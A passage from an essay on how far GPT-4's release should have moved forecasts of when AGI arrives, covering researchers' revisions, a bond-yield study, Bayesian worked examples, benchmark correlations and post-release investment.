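GPT-4 was part of Hinton's reasoning. He told *MIT Technology Review* in early May that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He inferred that the models might have a better learning method than the brain. He also stressed that identical copies of a digital model can learn from different data and pool the results, which people can't do. The argument about pooling was just as strong before GPT-4, and the argument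 about connections needed only a model that knew a great deal, which GPT-3 and PaLM already did. Hinton has also said he was impressed by PaLM's ability to explain why a joke is funny, a result from April 2022.

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 5 April he wrote on his blog that he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, and gave an unexpected acceleration in AI as the reason. He was struck that machines could now converse well enough to pass for human. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once placed human-level AI decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. His point about conversation applies to ChatGPT at least as well as to GPT-4, and he didn't say how much each had influenced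 him.

Specialists in forecasting AI still disagreed widely eight months after GPT-4's release. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, published a dialogue about their timelines on LessWrong. Each gave a median estimate of the time until AI could do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or about 2027, 2036 and 2063.

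Cotra's date was about four years earlier than the one she published in 2022, and Kokotajlo's was about two years earlier than his from 2021, though their definitions had also changed. Both shifts are much smaller than the 36-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates. If GPT-4 had been strong evidence on the points that divided Kokotajlo and Erdil, their dates would probably be closer.

### Bond yields around model releases

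Investors have money at stake, so they may form their beliefs more carefully than people answering a survey. Andrews and Farboodi looked for evidence of those beliefs in US government bond yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at its current price, and it falls when demand for the bond rises.

The starting point is a standard argument about saving. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect it to kill them. If more investors came to believe either, they would want fewer bonds, and long-term yields should rise. Greater uncertainty would tend to lower yields, because it makes people save as a precaution.

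In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after it, then repeated this with 15 days on each side. They used a regression to separate the effects of releases whose windows overlapped. They also drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often yields changed as much around those dates.

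Yields fell after a release by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the decline lasted about six weeks. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, a result this extreme would arise about 4 percent of the time with the shorter window if releases had no connection with yields. With the longer window the figure was 13 percent, which is weak evidence. A second test, which shifted the yields backwards and forwards in time relative to the release dates, gave 8 percent for the shorter window and 15 percent for the longer one.

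The economists also sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved. It moved earlier at the time of 17 releases and later at the time of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 where the date moved earlier. This makes a connection with AI more plausible, because a general decline in yields that happened to coincide with the releases would have no obvious reason to follow Metaculus.

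In the September 2025 version, which covered only 2023 and 2024, yields moved no further than usual around releases, but they moved down more consistently. Andrews and Farboodi had expected the opposite, since important news should cause larger movements but could push yields in either direction.

The overall finding does not depend on GPT-4's release, because the results stayed similar when the economists left out any single date. For the same reason, readers can learn very little about GPT-4 itself from the study, which gives no separate estimate for that release. Such an estimate would be almost useless anyway. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, and frightened investors typically buy government bonds in a banking crisis, which lowers yields. Anthropic also released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, so the two releases count as one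 date.

It's also unclear what the fall means for AGI timelines. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to almost 1.5 points of annual growth, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large. On that reading, investors came to see a transformation as less likely while Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier.

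Other explanations fit better with good news about AI. The gains might go mainly to wealthy people, who save more of their income and so buy more bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of models that anyone can download, so the combined effect of AI news on yields may be smaller than the 30 dates suggest.

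### Why people moved when they did

When someone changes a forecast in the month of a release, the release may have prompted them to rethink the question without giving them new evidence. In a comment on the Metaculus drop of 2022, Kokotajlo wrote that people often change their forecasts because they have thought the arguments through again, which they tend to do when "splashy events" prompt them to revisit and discuss their timelines. He had changed his own forecast that spring, after nearly two years away from the question, mostly because he tried to model it seriously. The change came close to the releases of PaLM and Gato, but neither was his main reason.

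Within about ten days of GPT-4's release, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and the letter that Bengio signed appeared. Hinton's warnings followed. Anyone who revised a forecast in May had heard all of this and could hardly have said how much each event contributed to the revision.

People also influence each other. Metaculus shows the community's current estimate to anyone who opens a question, and many of the researchers who answered the 2023 survey must have read about Hinton and Bengio. Suppose ten forecasters each study GPT-4 and move their dates two years earlier, and 90 others then do the same because the first ten did. The record contains 100 changes, but no more evidence about AI than the first ten had. Deferring to better-informed people can be sensible, but a later reader would be wrong to count all 100 changes as independent judgements.

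Some readers extrapolated from the movement itself. In the LessWrong discussion, one fitted a straight line to the Metaculus dates for the harder question and found that they were moving 5.5 years earlier each year. Extended forward, the line reached AGI in October 2025. A line fitted only to the dates since the start of 2022 moved 16 years earlier each year and reached AGI on October 31, 2023. Both calculations assume that forecasters would keep being surprised in the same direction at the same rate, which the earlier record gave little reason to expect. After GPT-3, the community had moved the date for the easier question more than 20 years earlier, and then, by Alexander's account, added back about 15 of those years for almost no reason.

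A late response can be reasonable. Critics in the same discussion argued that anyone who was going to change their forecast should have done so years earlier, because people with access to GPT-3 could already see the direction of progress. A commenter replied that most people had no access. To an outsider, early reports about language models sounded as excited as cryptocurrency promotions, and only direct use could distinguish GPT-4 from IBM's Watson, which had been heavily advertised and then disappointed. The public releases therefore gave outsiders new evidence. An insider who changed their forecast by as much in March 2023 was either reacting to something else or correcting an old mistake.

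Some people did not move to earlier dates. On 26 March 2023 titotal, a commenter on Leong's post, predicted no AGI within ten years. He expected a bubble like the dot-com boom, which would deflate once people found that deep learning does badly where data are scarce or mistakes have serious consequences. Matthew Barnett, who had conceded his bet on benchmarks ten days earlier, did not change his predicted date.

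## How large an update GPT-4 justified

After seeing the same model, people changed their AGI forecasts by anywhere from zero years to decades. We can use Bayes' rule to work out what each of them must have expected of GPT-4 beforehand for the change to make sense.

### Published estimates

Very few people published an estimate of how far GPT-4 alone should move an AGI forecast. The closest estimate is Cotra's likelihood ratio of about three, which predates the release and covers two years of evidence and rethinking.

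In *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant said their timeline had not changed, because the only new ability that really surprised them was GPT-4's handling of images as well as text. Another said some of what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do was no great surprise to people who followed the field closely, but still thought long timelines had become less likely. They reasoned that the longer progress continues, the less time remains for an unexpected slowdown before AGI.

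For some people, the size of the update depended on how they defined AGI. Andy Matuschak wrote in his public notes that GPT-4 was already "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks. Anyone who defines AGI that way should have moved its date to 2023. But meeting that definition is not evidence about when a system will do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people, which is the event in the example below.

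### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that someone gives a 20 percent chance to AGI by 2032, 40 percent to AGI between 2033 and 2050, and 40 percent to AGI later or never.

The first observer has ignored AI since 2021 and learns about everything at once in March 2023, including PaLM, Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They treat it all as a single observation. They judge that such a run of results had a 50 percent chance if AGI arrives by 2032, 25 percent if it arrives by 2050, and 10 percent otherwise. Multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood gives

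0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10
0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10
0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

The products add up to 0.24, so the probability of AGI by 2032 becomes 0.10 / 0.24, or 42 percent.

The second observer has the same starting probabilities but has already taken ChatGPT and the earlier results into account. The only news is that OpenAI's next model is as good as GPT-4 turned out to be. They would have given that an 80 percent chance if AGI is near, 70 percent if it arrives between 2033 and 2050, and 55 percent if it comes later or never. The first figure isn't higher because a company can release a disappointing model even when AGI is near. The last is fairly high because many people who expected AGI to come late still expected larger models to keep improving.

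| | By 2032 | 2033–2050 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Likelihood of all results of 2021–23 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| First observer's new probability | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Likelihood of GPT-4, given the earlier results | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Second observer's new probability | 24% | 42% | 33% |

The two observers' updates differ just as much when measured in years. If the probability for 2033–2050 is spread evenly across those 18 years, both observers start with a median in mid-2046. The first observer's median moves about ten years earlier, to 2036, and the second's moves about two and a half years earlier, to late 2043.

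Nobody can look these likelihoods up, so it is worth checking how much the second observer's answer depends on each of them.

| Change to the second observer's numbers | AGI by 2032 |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Start at 5% for AGI by 2032, the rest divided equally | 6% |
| Start at 40%, the rest divided equally | 46% |
| GPT-4 certain if AGI is near (1.00 instead of 0.80) | 29% |
| GPT-4 half as likely if AGI arrives in 2033–2050 (0.35) | 31% |
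| GPT-4 half as likely if AGI comes later or never (0.275) | 29% |
| Both of the last two changes | 39% |
| GPT-4 equally likely in all three cases | 20% |

The size of the update depends most on how unlikely GPT-4 would have been if AGI were far off. Arguing that GPT-4 was what one would expect shortly before AGI adds little, because the second observer had already given it an 80 percent chance in that case, and that can rise only to 100. A large update requires an argument that people who expected AGI to arrive late should have been surprised by GPT-4. The superforecasters who had expected low exam scores and low spending had reason to be surprised. People who reasoned from compute, as Cotra did, had much less reason, as did Marcus, who expected the model to be impressive.

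The starting probability has a large effect on the final probability but little on the multiplier, which stays between about 1.15 and 1.27 in the second and third rows. Two people who start at 5 and 40 percent and agree completely about GPT-4 end at 6 and 46 percent. This may partly explain why the three specialists in the November 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* still had medians decades apart after months of using the same model.

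### Readers who had ignored the earlier results

The numbers justify the first observer's jump from 20 to 42 percent, but GPT-4 accounts for only a small part of it. Dividing the likelihoods for the whole period by those for GPT-4 alone gives likelihoods of about 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18 for the earlier results. If the first observer had caught up with the field just before the release, they would already have been at 37 percent, and GPT-4 would have added the other five points.

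People who learned from GPT-4 how far AI had come were right to revise their AGI forecasts by a lot, but they would be wrong to conclude that AI progress had suddenly sped up in March 2023.

Barnett made his large update before GPT-4 came out. In a 2022 post, *Updating my AI timelines*, he wrote that his views had changed substantially over the previous few months. He did not change his forecast date when GPT-4 was released. Someone in the second observer's position should respond in roughly this way, although the example suggests a small update rather than none.

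### The largest gain a result allows

Even without choosing a likelihood for every hypothesis, one can put a ceiling on how far a result should raise any of them. Write H for a hypothesis, such as AGI by 2032, and E for the result. Bayes' rule can then take the form

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

where P(E) is the probability the observer gave the result beforehand, averaged over all the hypotheses. P(E given H) is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and therefore

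P(H given E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

A result can multiply the probability of a hypothesis by at most 1/P(E), where P(E) is the probability the observer gave that result beforehand. Someone who thought there was a 60 percent chance of a model as good as GPT-4 could multiply their probability of AGI by 2032 by at most 1.67, which would take it from 20 percent to 33 percent. In the example above, the second observer's P(E) was 0.66, so they could have reached at most 30 percent. They reached only 24 percent because they had given GPT-4 an 80 percent chance under the early hypothesis instead of 100 percent.

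In an essay written soon after GPT-4's release, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will later rise to x times its current value. He was writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the same arithmetic applies to AGI dates. A person who went from 10 to 40 percent on AGI by 2032 because of GPT-4 should have given such a model at most a one-in-four chance beforehand. If they had expected it, either something else changed their mind or their 10 percent was a mistake.

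Carlsmith takes the second possibility seriously because it happened to him. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant systems by then at 65 percent. Together these figures implied only about an 8 percent risk if the systems did arrive. He soon realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced such a system, and he more than doubled his estimate. He advises people in this position to say "oops" and adopt the better number, since defending the old one for consistency would preserve the error. The bound therefore implies that GPT-4 could not have been the whole reason for a large change, but the change may still have been right.

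He also said that, on reflection, the newest models had not much surprised him and shouldn't have, but that trying one made the prospect of advanced AI feel real to him for the first time. That feeling was not further evidence about when AGI would arrive.

The bound is reached when the hypothesis guarantees the result. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Katja Grace. Passengers on a boat drifting down a river think there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten would kill them, so their risk of death is 8 percent. When they pass the one-mile point and see no sign, the risk rises to 10 percent, a factor of 1/0.8. This small rise is correct even though they expected to see no sign.

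The forum participant who found long timelines less likely after unsurprising results was reasoning similarly. If AGI by 2032 requires that progress doesn't stall, then a person who had put the chance of a stall by 2023 at 20 percent should raise their probability of early AGI by a quarter when progress continues. This can happen repeatedly, but each increase uses up some of the probability they had assigned to a stall.

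Carlsmith also points out that a careful forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, contrary to a common belief. The second observer started with a 20 percent probability of early AGI and thought it 66 percent likely that GPT-4 would be strong, which would raise that probability by about four points. A weak GPT-4, which they gave a 34 percent chance, would lower it by about eight points, to 12 percent. A small rise was therefore more likely than a larger fall, but the two changes average to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

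The bound requires an honest estimate of P(E), which depends on how the result is described. Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast gave about a one-in-three chance of an MMLU score above GPT-4's 86.4 percent. If the result is described as a score at least that high, the maximum factor is nearly three, but by March 2023 anyone who had used ChatGPT should have thought a high score more likely, which lowers the maximum. A score of exactly 86.4 percent was improbable regardless of when AGI arrives, so describing the result that narrowly raises the maximum without making the evidence any stronger.

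The first observer gave the whole run of results a probability, P(E), of 0.24, so the results could have raised that observer's probability of early AGI by a factor of about four at most. That limit may be too high for well-informed people. Alexander compared machine-learning researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by the time of ChatGPT and judged the forecasts about right overall. A researcher who gave such progress an even chance in 2016 could at most have doubled their probability of early AGI by 2023.

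### Ten exam passes are about one observation

OpenAI published dozens of test results for GPT-4, and counting each one as separate evidence for early AGI would make the update too large. Suppose ten exam passes each favour early AGI by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the passes were independent, the ratios would multiply to 1.5^10, or about 58, and an observer who started at 20 percent would end at about 94 percent.

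The passes are far from independent, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured this by applying a method from research on human intelligence to language models. Across eight benchmarks, the average correlation between two tests was 0.82, where 1 would mean they always rise and fall together. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and HumanEval, a single dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores.

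Krakauer gives a formula for the number of dimensions that a set of tests effectively measures:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If five tests had nothing in common, every λ would be 1 and d would be 5. His values are 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which give a d of about 1.2, so the ten passes count as roughly 1.2 observations. The combined likelihood ratio is then 1.5^1.2, or about 1.6, and the observer's probability rises from 20 to 29 percent.

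Krakauer calls his results provisional because his sample is small, and larger samples show somewhat weaker connections. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), put the share at 65.6 percent for 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews this research and mentions an average correlation of 0.73, but notes that some of the statistical models behind such findings fit the data poorly. Even with a share of 65.6 percent, and the rest spread as evenly as possible over the other directions, Krakauer's formula gives only about 2.3. The observer would end at 39 percent, far below 94.

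A good objection to using these correlations is that they arise partly because early models do badly on every test and later ones do well. An observer who already expects each new model to be better needs to know whether a model that beats expectations on one test also beats them on others. Krakauer's figures for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 come closer to measuring this, because those models are closer in age. Their average correlation was even higher, at 0.90, though it is based on eight models and four benchmarks.

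Results like GPT-4's failure on planning problems with disguised names, and its partial success on familiar tasks with altered rules, deserve more weight than another passed exam because they were hard to infer from its exam scores. Separate tests may also have become more informative since GPT-4's release. In Krakauer's data, the share of variation explained by one dimension fell to 64 percent after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but that figure is based on only four models.

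### Low bars

Some critics of short timelines argue that success on a modest test is poor evidence that AGI is near, although failure would be good evidence that it isn't. They usually illustrate this with chess. A program that lost to beginners would be an unpromising candidate for general intelligence. But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess, and AGI did not follow within the next few years.

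If a model is likely to pass an exam whether AGI is near or far away, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a 2023 model would have a 95 percent chance of passing a given exam if AGI is near and a 70 percent chance if it is far away. A pass favours AGI being near by a factor of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4. A failure favours it being far away by a factor of 0.30 / 0.05, or 6. Someone who thought the two equally likely would raise their probability that AGI is near to 58 percent after a pass, or lower it to 14 percent after a failure.

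This is a good reason to be cautious about GPT-4's bar exam result. It applies less well to exams written after GPT-4 was trained, because anyone who believed that language models only retrieve what they have read would have expected GPT-4 to do badly on them.

The argument also applies to GPT-4's failures, which count heavily against a forecast only if it implied success by that date. GPT-4 did far worse than untrained people on the block puzzles, which is strong evidence that GPT-4 itself was nowhere near AGI. The result is much weaker evidence about AGI by 2032, because people who expected AGI that soon didn't expect the models of 2023 to plan well.

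*Intrinsic limitations of GPT-4*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited such weaknesses to argue against focusing too much on language models as a precursor to AGI, or on short time horizons. Its author expected the success or failure of business applications over the following year to be informative. That was a sensible test, since doing useful work is harder than passing an exam.

### A release that came on schedule

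A surprising release date can be evidence about when AGI will arrive, apart from how good the model is. Suppose that in any given month a new flagship model has a 10 percent chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 7 percent chance if it is far away. A release then favours early AGI by a factor of about 1.4. But each month without one favours late AGI by a factor of 0.93 / 0.90, or about 1.03, and 11 such months cancel the effect of the release. People seldom notice the months without a release, so they can easily shorten their timelines at every launch and forget to lengthen them in between.

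By the time GPT-4 came out, its release date was almost no evidence about when AGI would arrive, because people who followed the field had been expecting the model for months. A March release was about equally likely whether AGI was near or far, so they could update only on the model's quality. People who had once expected GPT-4 in 2021 should have moved their AGI forecasts slightly later because of the delay, but they should have done so before March 2023.

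A strong release can justify a later AGI date if it falls short of expectations. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 in nearly every respect, yet Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely than before. The author had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's time horizon to eight hours by the time of writing. Progress was instead probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

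### GPT-4 as a sign and as a cause

GPT-4's release may have changed when AGI will arrive, as well as providing evidence about the date. A newspaper report that a bank is weak may be poor evidence about the bank's finances, but the bank may fail sooner if depositors believe the report and withdraw their money. Similarly, GPT-4 could have brought AGI closer by attracting investment, even if its abilities had surprised nobody.

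The combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew by 70 percent per year after GPT-4's release and reached almost half a trillion dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. If the trend held, the five companies would spend $770 billion in 2026, and in June 2026 Epoch AI reported that they were on track to do so.

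Measuring spending growth from GPT-4's release doesn't establish that GPT-4 caused the growth. John Dinsdale, an analyst at the research firm SRG, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The two releases were less than four months apart, so their effects are hard to separate using spending figures. GPT-4 may have persuaded companies that ChatGPT was more than a passing fad, but some of the spending would have happened without it.

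*Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* says that rivals would have rushed to catch up whenever anyone released an equivalent system. If so, OpenAI made the boom start earlier, and AGI will arrive sooner by at most the same amount of time. That amount is hard to estimate. Anthropic took almost a year to match GPT-4, but it was working under competitive pressure that OpenAI had helped to create.

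In a compute-based forecast, faster growth in spending on compute brings AGI forward. Suppose AGI requires 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Developers would reach that amount in 6.3 years if compute tripled every year and in 5.0 years if it quadrupled, a difference of 1.3 years. If AGI requires a million times GPT-4's compute, the difference is 2.6 years. The forecaster's probabilities for how much compute AGI requires stay the same, but developers meet each possible requirement sooner. A scaling sceptic would change their forecast less, because they think extra compute doesn't supply what is missing, although some of the money also pays for research into other methods.

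How much the investment that followed GPT-4 should have changed a person's AGI forecast depends on what they had assumed about spending. Someone who had predicted GPT-4's scores perfectly but expected investment to stay flat should have moved their date earlier as investment grew. Someone whose forecast already included rapidly growing budgets, as Cotra's did, should have done so only if budgets grew faster than they had assumed. Treating investors' enthusiasm as further evidence that AGI was close would be double counting when they were reacting to the same model.

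GPT-4's release may also help delay AGI. The forum participant whose timeline stayed the same lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 30 to 25 percent, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously. Those governments may regulate AI, and regulation was one of the delays Barnett expected.
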